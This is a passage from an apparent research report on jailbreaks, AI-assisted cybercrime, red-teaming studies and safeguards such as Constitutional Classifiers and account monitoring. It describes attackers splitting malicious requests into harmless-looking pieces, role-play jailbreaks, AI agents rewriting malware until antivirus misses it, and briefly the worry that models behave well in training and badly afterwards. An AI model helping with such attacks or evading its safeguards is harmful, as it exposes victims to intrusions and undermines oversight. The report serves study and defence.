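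Easier production did not always raise profits, because everyone else had the same tools. Website owners complained that they were earning less as people asked chatbots instead of searching Google. Some members thought men who paid for sexual conversations had become wary of automated replies, and advised a seller who worked with a real woman to advertise that and charge more.

Forums show only part of crime. Hughes and colleagues did not study organized gangs or government hackers, and someone with a profitable method has good reason to keep quiet about it. They reply that forum members would gain money and status from a method that worked, and did discuss AI in the areas where it was helping them. This is a fair argument about beginners and small-time sellers, but it is much weaker for people who never needed customers on a forum.

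### What OpenAI caught in 2024 and 2025

In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft reported that five groups linked to the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used OpenAI's models for tasks such as research, translation and fixing code. The companies concluded that the groups had gained little they could not have got from other tools.

By October 2025, OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks that broke its rules, including hackers, organized scammers and propagandists. Most added ChatGPT to methods they already used. One scam network asked ChatGPT to remove long dashes from its text, apparently because people had started to treat them as a sign of AI writing.

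In one of the report's three hacking cases, a Russian-speaking malware developer used several accounts to work on programs that stole passwords and controlled other people's computers. ChatGPT refused his openly malicious requests, including one for a keylogger, so he asked for smaller pieces of code and probably assembled them himself. The Korean-language group that wanted help with browser extensions also drafted phishing emails about cryptocurrency. A Chinese-language group wrote phishing emails in several languages and worked on malware. Its targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American research institutes.

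The Chinese-language group was not especially careful. It discussed in detail how to encrypt its malware's messages but used a simple key that never changed, and it left implausible contact details in its emails. In this case outsiders had evidence of real attacks. The security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had tracked overlapping activity, and at least one email address used to open a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. This is stronger evidence of step three, someone using the output against a victim, than OpenAI's records alone could provide, because OpenAI cannot see what users do with an answer after they copy it.

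OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given any of these hackers a new ability, but the models could still have helped them do more of what they could already do. A group that can write convincing emails in Japanese without hiring a translator, or fix its malware in an hour instead of a day, can attack more people with the same staff. OpenAI thought the Chinese-language group wanted small gains in efficiency.

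### How much of this needed a jailbreak?

These studies count accounts, networks and products rather than jailbreaks, so we can't give the exact share of misuse that involved jailbreaks. But much of the serious misuse up to 2025 seems not to have needed them. OpenAI wrote that the hackers in its October report had generally made requests that would have been innocent coming from someone else.

Of the nine criminal chatbots that Lin and colleagues tested, four depended on a jailbreak and four used models that did not need one. The ninth, BadGPT, used GPT-3.5, but it is less clear how. Nearly all of the free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT contained a jailbreak. People who wanted a chatbot that would discuss anything therefore relied on jailbreaks much more than experienced hackers did when they wanted help with part of a program.

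Jailbreaks also became less dependable. From late 2024, forum members complained that new ones were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. Some members moved to open-weight models on their own computers, where no company could block jailbreaks, but these models were slower and generally worse. Hughes and colleagues, who criticize the AI industry in other respects, concluded that safeguards were making it harder for beginners to misuse the models at scale. In 2026, members were still sharing jailbreaks, which had become more elaborate.

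### When models began to carry out attacks

Until 2025, most reports described people who asked a chatbot for text or code and then used it themselves. An AI agent can instead run a command on a computer, read the result and decide what to do next. If a program fails, the agent can try to fix it, which a human programmer had to do in Pa Pa and colleagues' tests in 2023.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used Claude to develop malware, and 80% had used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Most were still using Claude to prepare attacks, and only 54 had used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a victim's network.

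The study gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together how threatening the user seemed, how much Claude contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

Successful attacks may not have risen by the same amount. Because the score is a sum, an account that produced working malware could score highly without having attacked anyone. Anthropic chose this method to find dangerous users before they had victims. The share also depends on which accounts Anthropic investigated. For example, if it found 100 serious accounts and 200 minor ones in the first period, then 100 serious accounts and 79 minor ones in the second, the share would rise from a third to 56% with no increase in serious misuse.

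Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably left out many brief or clumsy attempts. But the kinds of help people asked for also changed. Requests related to finding user accounts on a network became 8.9% more common, while requests related to phishing became 8.6% less common and those related to developing tools became 12% less common. These changes are modest but fit a move from preparing attacks to carrying them out.

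The account with the maximum score of 100 belonged to an espionage campaign that Anthropic had exposed in November 2025. The attackers broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. They used 30 recognized hacking techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. Unlike those accounts, the attackers had connected Claude Code to existing hacking tools and let it carry out much of the attack, including choosing what to do next. Hughes and colleagues cite a rebuttal suggesting that such attempts often failed, so the campaign's success in some places does not mean that an agent could do this reliably.

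Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of its hacking cases, AI agents carried out or coordinated the work, while people picked the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

One case involved a Russian-speaking spy whose activity matched that of Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. The operation targeted more than 20 organizations, many of them in Ukraine, and copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that made drone parts. The spy had AI agents check whether security software could detect the malware. If it could, the agents changed the malware and tested it again until the software no longer detected it. Security firms had warned about self-rewriting malware since early 2023, but their demonstrations had no victims. Microsoft independently described another part of this operation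 in July 2026, in which the attackers infected devices through hotel Wi-Fi.

Other cases involved suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and access keys that programmers had left in the code. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same attacker then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which give access to an account without a password, from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. The group also stole victims' keys for AI services and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

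These cases reach step three, since real organizations lost data. Step four, more harm than existing tools would have caused, is harder to establish because nobody can rerun the attacks without Claude. ShinyHunters was already stealing data on a large scale before it had these agents. Anthropic judges that operations like these would have needed many skilled people a year earlier, which is an informed opinion rather than a measurement. But the attacks were fast and involved few people, so the agents very likely added to the harm.

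Anthropic says that it chose the most notable cases and that they are not typical, so they can't be used to estimate how common such attacks are. Each company also sees only its own users, and OpenAI found that attackers increasingly used several companies' models. No company sees what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers. One person can open many accounts, so 832 accounts may belong to far fewer people. A rise in bans can result from more misuse or better detection, and the totals leave out people who avoid detection.

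The companies also have an interest in what they report. Reporting disrupted attacks makes a provider look vigilant, and OpenAI benefits from finding that its models refused openly malicious requests. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies can make a few experiments sound like a major trend. Their study is a useful check because it relies on what criminals wrote to each other.

They extended it to July 2026 and found that forum members had begun using Claude widely for programming from January. Beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful from it. Many others finished a program but could not make money from it, and some people who lived on fraud supplemented their income with low-paid manual work. That seems to contradict Anthropic's claim that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, although the two sources cover very different people.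 Anthropic picked out the most successful misusers it could find, while people with a working attack have little reason to ask for help on a forum.

The finding that AI models gave attackers little additional help was reasonable in 2023 and 2024, when a chatbot supplied text and faulty code and a person had to do everything else. It no longer holds for capable attackers, who can now have an AI agent do much of the work of breaking in, searching a network and copying data. It may still be roughly true for many beginners.

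## Were the workarounds foreseeable?

People had been warning about the misuse of language models for years before ChatGPT. Some predicted that users would get past a chatbot's rules, and others named particular misuses, such as spam or extremist propaganda. The timing and the amount of harm were much harder to predict, and these are what a company most needs to know before it releases a model.

### Warnings before 2022

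In 2016, Twitter users provoked Microsoft's chatbot Tay into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers, and Microsoft took it down. The company said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI laboratory DeepMind on finding such oversights in advance, opens with that explanation. After Tay, any company with a public chatbot had reason to expect that users would try to corrupt it, sometimes with attacks the company had not anticipated.

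Lawfare's article on ChatGPT recalled that OpenAI at first refused to release GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, in 2019. OpenAI then published the model in stages. McKee and Noever (2022) write in *Chatbots in a Botnet World* that OpenAI saw particular risks to journalism and spam filters, and that researchers at the time mainly feared fake news and phishing. These fears were a good forecast of what people would ask for, and by 2023 ChatGPT wrote phishing emails and false news articles for anyone who worded the request suitably. The consequences were forecast less well, at least for fake news, because a propagandist's main difficulty turned out to be finding readers.

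McGuffie and Newhouse, of the Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism and extremism, tested GPT-3 for *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020) and found it significantly better than GPT-2 at writing extremist text. They considered OpenAI's precautions strong, and were more worried that extremists could use an unregulated copy of the technology to recruit people on a large scale.

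As predicted, models outside any company's control appeared. WormGPT's seller said he had built it on one, and Dolly answered most forbidden questions without a jailbreak. But the forecast's reassuring description of OpenAI's precautions as strong did not stay accurate, since six of the nine criminal chatbots that Lin and colleagues tested ran on OpenAI's own models. The description was reasonable in September 2020, when only selected developers and researchers could use GPT-3. It became less reasonable when OpenAI dropped the waitlist and then offered a free chatbot to the public. The prediction about recruitment is harder to judge, because the main sources on misuse, criminal forums and providers' threat reports, contain little about it.

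OpenAI's own rules were the most complete forecast of how people would misuse its models. Its 2021 list for GPT-3 already covered most of the harmful output that users got from ChatGPT a year later. OpenAI knew which misuses to expect partly from experience, because it had caught hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3.

### What testers found in 2022

Perez and colleagues tested a chatbot built on DeepMind's model Gopher. They used Gopher to write half a million questions, put these to the chatbot and had another model flag the offensive replies. The chatbot replied offensively to 18,444 of the questions, or 3.7%. The researchers then trained the questioning model to provoke such replies, and its success rate rose above 40%. It did this largely through repetition, with 78% of its questions containing the word "invisible", such as what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Jailbreakers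 later did much the same, finding a wording that worked and reusing it.

The Gopher chatbot followed written instructions to behave well but had no refusal training like ChatGPT's, so its failure rate is a poor guide to ChatGPT's. The paper by Perez and colleagues is more useful for its comparison of attackers and defenders. Defenders have to stop every attack, because an attacker needs only one success. Attackers may also think of harms that the defenders never tested for, and an attack on one model often works on another. But the paper argued that a company can run far more tests than an outsider, can look inside the model, knows details that outsiders don't, and can fix faults before anyone exploits them.

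The attackers' advantages mattered as much as the paper suggested. Once DAN had worked for one person, others could copy it, and Adversa AI said its prompt worked on four chatbots. Most of the company's advantages were weaker than they seemed. Limits on how often each person can use a chatbot do not stop a very large number of people from trying a few times each, and the release-day jailbreaks required no knowledge of ChatGPT's inner workings. The company could still act first, but that helps only with faults it can find and fix.

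For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic instead had 324 American crowdworkers try to make its chatbots behave badly, in 38,961 recorded conversations. The chatbots came in three sizes and four types, one of which was trained with RLHF, the method OpenAI used for ChatGPT. Larger RLHF models were harder to provoke, according to an automatic score for harmlessness, but Anthropic had trained them to do well on that same score, which limits how far the result supports OpenAI's approach. The workers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with model size. Even the best-protected models gave some harmful answers.

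The conversations left out two kinds of attack that became common within weeks of ChatGPT's release. One was asking for malicious code. The researchers saw no attacks that asked for code, although Anthropic had trained its models partly on Python programs. The other was a kind of role-play that Anthropic's staff discovered while informally testing the RLHF model. When they asked it to play a malevolent character, it wrote offensive text. DAN used the same basic idea, which Anthropic had described in print about three months before Walker posted his prompt.

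The crowdworkers may have missed this because Anthropic paid them a fixed sum for every five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some filled in the same template again and again, and about 50 people produced 80% of the attacks. Walker spent an hour and a half on a single prompt, which would have been a bad use of a crowdworker's time. The workers also may not have known enough to judge an answer about making a bomb or a drug, and Ganguli and colleagues were unsure how to evaluate such answers without experts.

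The researchers called the space of possible harms "unknown and unbounded". They also noted that most organizations have strong reasons to keep such test results private because they may be embarrassing. Outsiders trying to predict how ChatGPT would fail therefore had little to go on besides a few papers like this one.

### A filter that failed twice in 2,447 tests

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to build a filter for a model that continued short pieces of fan fiction. The filter had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. The team paid contractors to write passages that the filter would wrongly accept, trained it on thousands of these and repeated the process.

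On ordinary text, the final filter missed only two of 2,447 injuries, although it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations. The team's first version had also missed two, so the additional training made no measurable difference to this result.

It did make the filter harder to attack. Contractors had needed an average of 20 minutes to fool the first version, or 13 minutes with software that suggested which words to change. The final version took them 44 minutes, or 26 with the software. Doubling the time is progress, but one person could still fool the filter several times in an afternoon.

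The attackers may have had the easier task. While gathering attacks, the team counted a passage as a success if the filter estimated the chance of an injury at below 5%, but in the test on ordinary text the cutoff was about 0.2%. However, one of the researchers later got below the stricter cutoff, with a score of 0.10%, after spending about 40 minutes writing a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The researcher could write the ending as well as the beginning, whereas a chatbot's user has to get the model to write the ending.

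Redwood originally aimed to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never failed. Ziegler (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]* wrote in September that the team "fell well short" and regretted that its first announcement had been too positive. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the filter learning to recognize the style of the contractors' attacks, without becoming more reliable against other kinds. Similarly, Claude v1.3 and the November 2023 version of ChatGPT refused even harmless questions that looked like known jailbreaks.

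Ziegler left open the possibility of a reliable filter. The team had used small models, most of the contractors' examples were borderline cases, and it had updated the filter only once while collecting attacks with its best tools. But the project was a warning that a filter could do well on ordinary text, be trained hard against attacks and still be beaten by a determined person in under an hour. OpenAI's problem was harder because it had many forbidden subjects instead of one, and the public could choose its own methods.

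### The arithmetic of a million users

Suppose a chatbot is so well protected that only one try in 100,000 gets a forbidden answer. According to McKee and Noever, ChatGPT had a million users in its first week. If each of them tries once, the chance that nobody succeeds is:

(1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e^−10 ≈ 0.005%

On average, ten people would succeed. The same success rate gives very different results in tests of different sizes.

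| Number of tries | Average number of successes | Chance that nobody succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 38,961, as in Anthropic's study | 0.4 | 68% |
| 500,000, as in DeepMind's first test | 5 | 0.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.005% |

A company that ran a test as large as Anthropic's would therefore probably see no successful attempts in testing, then see some within a week of releasing the chatbot. To have a 95% chance that none of a million attempts succeeds, it would have to reduce the success rate to about one in 20 million. Confirming such a low rate would take almost 60 million test attempts with none succeeding, about 1,500 times the number of conversations in Anthropic's test.

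These figures assume that every user tries exactly once, that every try has the same chance of success, and that no try affects another. None of these assumptions is true. Most of ChatGPT's first million users were probably not trying to break it. If only 1% of them tried, once each, there would be a 90% chance that nobody succeeded. If those 10,000 people tried ten times each, that chance would fall to 37%.

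People also tend to try similar things, so a thousand tries may amount to only a few dozen different ones, which makes a first success less likely. Once somebody succeeds and posts the prompt, though, other people can paste it in and no longer face odds of one in 100,000. DeepMind could run half a million tests by machine, but these would reveal a role-playing jailbreak only if some of the questions involved role-play.

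The assumed success rate also made ChatGPT's rules seem far more reliable than they were. Even without a jailbreak, the March 2023 version answered about one in 150 of Shen and colleagues' questions about fraud. At that rate, a thousand independent tries would all fail only about 0.1% of the time. Anyone who expected a large audience and rules that failed anywhere near this often could have predicted that someone would get past them almost immediately. The calculation doesn't measure how harmful the answers would be.

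### What OpenAI knew

On the day it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI admitted that the model would sometimes respond to harmful instructions and warned that its filter would miss some unsafe content and wrongly flag some safe content. It also wrote that ChatGPT was sensitive to small changes in wording and to repeated attempts, so it might claim not to know something and then answer correctly when the user rephrased the question. OpenAI presented this as a problem with ordinary questions and did not mention that rephrasing might also get past refusals, although many of the first jailbreaks worked that way.

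In December 2022, people who worried about the dangers of AI argued over whether the workarounds had surprised OpenAI. Some thought they had. They believed OpenAI had tried hard but employed nobody who was really creative at breaking things, let alone anyone who could match the whole internet. They also pointed out that ChatGPT often claimed to be incapable of things that it did moments later when someone asked differently, which they took as a sign that the people who trained it believed its refusals would hold.

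Others found this implausible. The jailbreaks were easy to find, OpenAI had admitted that harmful requests would sometimes work, and Anthropic's staff had discovered role-play attacks with only informal testing. They thought companies could already find the faults but did not know how to fix them. ChatGPT's false claims about itself were weak evidence, because it said many false things that OpenAI did not want it to say. It might have learned a few true statements about its limits from its trainers, then made similar statements where they did not apply.

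The second group had the better evidence on whether OpenAI expected jailbreaks at all. OpenAI's launch notice said the model would sometimes obey harmful instructions, so the company had presumably seen it do so. But "sometimes" could mean one request in ten or one in a million, and OpenAI published no estimate of how quickly users would succeed or on how many subjects. The company could therefore still have been surprised by the scale of the problem.

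OpenAI's quick updates to ChatGPT also do not show whether it foresaw the jailbreaks. It would have updated quickly whether it had planned to collect jailbreaks from the public or was alarmed by them.

The critics suggested a way to avoid such arguments in future. Before a release, a company could write down the attacks it knew about and publish a hash of each one, a short code computed from the text. Nobody can work out the attack from the hash, but once users have found the attack themselves, the company can reveal its text and anyone can check that it produces the same hash. This would prove what the company had known without helping anyone copy the attack. The method would be less useful when the company knew of an attack in general terms but users worded it differently, since changing one letter changes the whole hash.

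### The case for releasing it anyway

If OpenAI did foresee the workarounds, it still had to decide whether to delay the release. It argued publicly that it learned from each release, and credited its experience with GPT-3 and Codex for some of ChatGPT's safety measures. OpenAI hoped users would report problems it didn't know about, and held a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credit for its services. It was particularly interested in harmful answers that could come up in "real-world, non-adversarial conditions", when nobody was trying to cause them, but it also asked about new kinds of risk.

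The research of 2022 supports part of this argument. None of Anthropic's 324 workers asked for malicious code, but ChatGPT's users were doing so within weeks. The public had a much wider range of skills and interests than a company could easily hire. According to an account of ChatGPT's development that Willison quoted in March 2023, OpenAI had one chatbot attack another and added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data. A company that knows about more kinds of attack can include more of them in such training.

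Some of those who thought OpenAI had expected the jailbreaks also defended the release on other grounds. They argued that people could find most of the forbidden information with a search engine, and that a user who had to invent a play to get it saved hardly any time. Such a user also couldn't easily complain that the chatbot had misled them. A visible failure might even do some good, because other researchers would try to succeed where OpenAI had failed. But these defenders still had doubts about the release, because they thought the excitement over ChatGPT would speed up the development of more dangerous AI.

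OpenAI arguably did not need a public release to find faults that were already known. Role-play attacks had already been described in print, and a few programmers with access to the model could have asked it for malware before November. Ganguli and colleagues had suggested giving more experts access, or telling testers that code was a possible target. A larger private test would have taught OpenAI some of the same lessons, but not how fast a jailbreak spreads or how people alter it after an update.

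Another objection is that knowing about a fault is useful only if the company can fix it. The average success rate of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested barely changed between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, though by June the public had been supplying examples for half a year. OpenAI got plenty of information from the release but took much longer to turn it into protection, and in the meantime other people bore the risk of whatever users did with the answers.

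The argument for release was reasonable in ChatGPT's case, because its answers in late 2022 gave people little they could not get elsewhere. But the argument holds only when failures are small enough to learn from. A company that releases a model able to help someone make a biological weapon cannot rely on finding out afterwards which safeguards were missing.

Some commentators drew this wider lesson at the time, comparing ChatGPT with Redwood's filter and arguing that training a model on its failures makes them rarer but never eliminates them. They also expected the aims of the training to conflict, since punishing unhelpful answers can encourage false ones, and punishing offensive answers can encourage evasive ones. They thought OpenAI would probably reduce the jailbreaks to a tolerable level, as companies do with other security problems. But they were troubled that a leading AI company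 had tried hard to control what its model said, had failed within a day, and had no better method ready for systems whose first serious failure might be a disaster.

The comparison with Redwood is loose, because Redwood trained a separate filter and OpenAI mainly trained the chatbot itself. The commentators also worried that a more capable AI might behave well during training and badly afterwards. Jailbreaks provide almost no evidence about this, because in a jailbreak the model does what a user wants instead of what the company wants. But the commentators' more modest prediction was accurate. By late 2024 members of criminal forums were complaining that new jailbreaks soon stopped working, but they were still sharing new ones in 2026.

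### What the warnings missed

Perez and colleagues had worried that attackers would use language models to attack commercial chatbots automatically and on a large scale. Researchers announced an automatic method in July 2023, but hobbyists wrote most of the first months' jailbreaks by hand. The crowdworkers in Anthropic's study had no audience and no reason to improve on each other's attempts, so even a much larger study of that kind would have been a poor model of a Reddit forum.

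Testers in 2022 also looked for harm in what the model wrote. This works for racist jokes, which are offensive whoever asks for them. But much of the serious misuse that OpenAI later found involved innocent-looking requests, and a tester would have had no reason to mark those conversations as failures, however many they read.

People who worried about misuse early on were also wrong about which kind would become serious first. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 partly over concerns about fake news, but by 2026 the strongest evidence of added harm was for hacking. OpenAI had listed malware as a forbidden use in 2021, but the list could not show how the danger would change once a model could run programs as well as write them.

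## What did companies and governments change, and does it hold?

OpenAI responded to the jailbreaks of 2023 mainly by retraining ChatGPT and blocking prompts that had become popular. Shen and colleagues found that the November 2023 update stopped most copied jailbreaks, but small changes in wording got the best one working again. Such patches always come late because they address prompts people have already used. Other measures that year were meant to find faults sooner or to make companies answerable for them.

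### The responses of 2023

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. More than 50 outside specialists, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, tried to get harmful answers from the model, and OpenAI used the results to train it further. This training directly targeted attempts to bypass the model's rules, but OpenAI admitted in its technical report that jailbreaks still existed. Such testing has since become normal at the largest developers.

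In April, OpenAI launched a bug bounty that offered $200 to $20,000 for reports of security flaws, such as a way to read another customer's chats. It excluded jailbreaks, reasoning that problems with a model's answers are not separate bugs the company can fix directly. Companies later changed their minds, and Anthropic was soon offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak.

In August, more than 2,200 people tried to break models from eight companies at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas. Each session lasted 50 minutes, about half the time Walker needed to write DAN. The organizers published their full results the following spring, and by then several of the companies had released newer models.

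Governments mostly asked for testing. On July 21, 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would have insiders and outsiders test their models before release and encourage people to report weaknesses. The promises set no standard for how well a model should resist jailbreaks and no penalty for breaking them. In October, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to give the government their test results, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

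In the United States, testing AI models before release is still voluntary. Rozen and Godoy of Reuters report that a government center already testing unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic added Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft in 2026. According to PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*, the White House has been working since June 2 on a framework that would give the government up to 30 days with a model before its release. The order that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 that same month was much harsher. It was a response to a reported jailbreak and came after the model's release.

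China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 15, 2023, require more of companies. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing it, adjust the model and report it to the authorities. The provider must also warn, restrict or cut off people who use the service for illegal purposes. Under a technical standard from February 2024, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. Few governments have set any limit on how often models refuse acceptable questions. But a model that passes a test by refusing plainly worded forbidden questions can still answer them when someone adds a jailbreak, as ChatGPT did with questions about fraud. China's list of illegal content also includes political speech, so getting past these rules is not always the kind of misuse this report covers.

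The European Union's AI Act, which negotiators agreed on in December 2023, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to red-team them, or test them against deliberate attacks, and document the results. This requirement took effect in August 2025. Developers must also reduce serious risks, but the law does not set a minimum number of hours that a model must withstand attacks.

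### Protection for the testers

A usage policy that lets a company ban criminals also lets it ban researchers who ask the same questions to test the model. In March 2024, more than 100 researchers and other specialists signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbor", a promise not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith and report their findings responsibly. Many software companies already make this promise to people who look for ordinary security flaws.

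Researchers seeking legal protection for testing AI models have had limited success. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting this work from the law against breaking digital locks. OpenAI currently bans "unsolicited safety testing". Bounty programs protect the people who join them, but the company chooses the subject, the rules and often the testers.

Companies do have reason to be cautious, because a criminal can claim to be a researcher. ChatGPT once wrote a phishing email after a user made that claim. A university or another independent body could vet researchers in advance so that companies wouldn't have to rely on the user's word, but this would exclude hobbyists like Walker, who found many of the early faults.

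### Filters around the model

By 2025, the leading companies no longer relied mainly on training models to refuse. They put other safeguards around the model that could block an answer even if a user got the model to produce it.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the most fully documented example, a pair of filters. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filters should allow and block. For instance, they should allow a recipe for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude then writes many sample requests and answers, both acceptable and unacceptable, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains one filter on the requests and the other on the answers. Both filters are language models, which partly meets Wei and colleagues' objection that a simple filter will miss meanings the chatbot can work out.

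Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours testing an early version of the filters, looking for a single jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. None succeeded, but the filters blocked too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power to be practical.

Anthropic then built a version that needed less compute and tested it with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86% of these worked without the filters and 4.4% worked with them. The filters increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000, an increase too small to rule out chance.

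In a week-long public demonstration in February 2025, anyone could try to get this version to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It held for five days. By the end, four participants had gotten answers to all eight, one of them with what Anthropic considered a universal jailbreak. Anthropic counted 339 serious participants, who together spent about 3,700 hours on it.

The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although it could normally have changed them in response to the attacks it saw. Still, the result fits the expectation that if enough people try to get past a filter, some will succeed.

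### A cheaper and stronger version

One of the first filters read only the request and the other only the answer, so attackers could get past them by making each look harmless by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic replaced the pair with a single filter that reads the answer together with the request. The new filter needed about 50% more computing power than the earlier ones, so the team put a less demanding filter in front of it. This checks everything and passes on only what looks suspicious, about a tenth of the traffic. When it wrongly flags a harmless exchange, the result is usually some extra computing time instead of a refusal.

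In the final version, the first check takes even less compute because it reuses numbers that Claude already computes while writing. Zhao and colleagues built a similar detector to find signs of harm inside a model.

Paid testers tried to get each version to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers called a weakness high-risk if one attack got a version to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

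| Version | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Attempts per weakness | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One filter for both | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Cheap filter first, then a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | None by paid testers |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | None |

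The improvement looks steady, but testers found few weaknesses in any version. If the final version were no better than the first, they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one weakness in 198,000 attempts. The questions and rewards also changed during the work. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the third version, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that other experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The lack of a universal jailbreak for the final version may therefore partly reflect who attacked it.

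A successful attack could also make the answers worse. In one test, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly when asked normally, but 32.3% and 49% with two different jailbreak methods. Such errors would be a serious problem for someone who needs a long series of correct instructions, although the gap between the two methods suggests that attackers could find one that reduces accuracy less.

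The fall in cost is more certain. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final version of the filters adds about 1% to the cost of running the model. When Anthropic ran it in the background on a month of real conversations, it flagged 0.05% of them, compared with 0.38% for the earlier filters.

A filter that blocks few conversations overall can still block a small group of people often. If one conversation in a thousand is about dangerous biology and the filter blocks half of those, it blocks only 0.05% of all conversations, but a biologist would find the service nearly useless. *BioFirewall* (2026) gives some idea of what specialists may face. It asked models to screen biological sequences, some from toxins and others harmless, and counted how often they refused the task entirely.

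| Model | Refused for toxins | Refused for harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

These refusals were on an unusual task, so they are weak evidence of what ordinary users would experience. But Opus refused almost as many of the toxins as Sonnet did, with less than a fifth of the false alarms, so a model can be cautious without having a high false-alarm rate.

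### Watching accounts and checking identities

Account monitoring can cover everything a person has done, rather than the single conversation a filter checks. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, noted in a report published before its 2026 test of chatbots that developers said they monitored how people used their models. One developer said it cut off users who broke its policies. Companies closed the accounts of the hackers and propagandists in their threat reports this way.

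Monitoring makes a slow jailbreak riskier for the attacker. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has a 20% chance of noticing an attack during each hour it continues. An attacker who needs ten minutes has a 96% chance of finishing unnoticed, but one who needs seven hours has only a 21% chance. The calculation assumes that the company acts as soon as it notices, which doesn't always happen, and attackers can switch to new or stolen accounts.

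Neither method works well when defenders and criminals ask for the same thing, as they often do in computer security, so AI companies have begun to consider who is asking. In February 2026, OpenAI started a program that lets security professionals get fewer refusals by verifying their identity. In April, Anthropic gave selected partners early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix weaknesses in their systems, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

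Verified access lets a company restrict unverified users without refusing every defender. But it favors large, established organizations, and independent researchers may struggle to qualify. It also makes a verified account more valuable to steal. ShinyHunters, the group that used AI agents to rob companies, was already stealing its victims' keys for AI services.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

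Most of the figures for these defenses come from the companies that built them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in November 2023, provides a more independent check and has tested more than 30 advanced models. But it depends on the companies for access. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with the safeguards removed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to demand such access.

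By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says these jailbreaks produced answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues had measured a larger drop in accuracy, so the institute's result is worse for the companies and suggests that skilled attackers can avoid much of that loss.

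The institute also found progress when it compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the earlier model to answer requests for help with biological misuse, and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to get answers from the later one.

Part of that difference comes from the second model's stronger safeguard, and part from the experts having to invent a jailbreak for it, whereas they used one that was already public against the first. If somebody published the seven-hour jailbreak, the next person might need only minutes, at least until the company blocked it. Still, making a model that resists known jailbreaks is an achievement, because most people who got past ChatGPT's rules in 2023 were copying existing ones.

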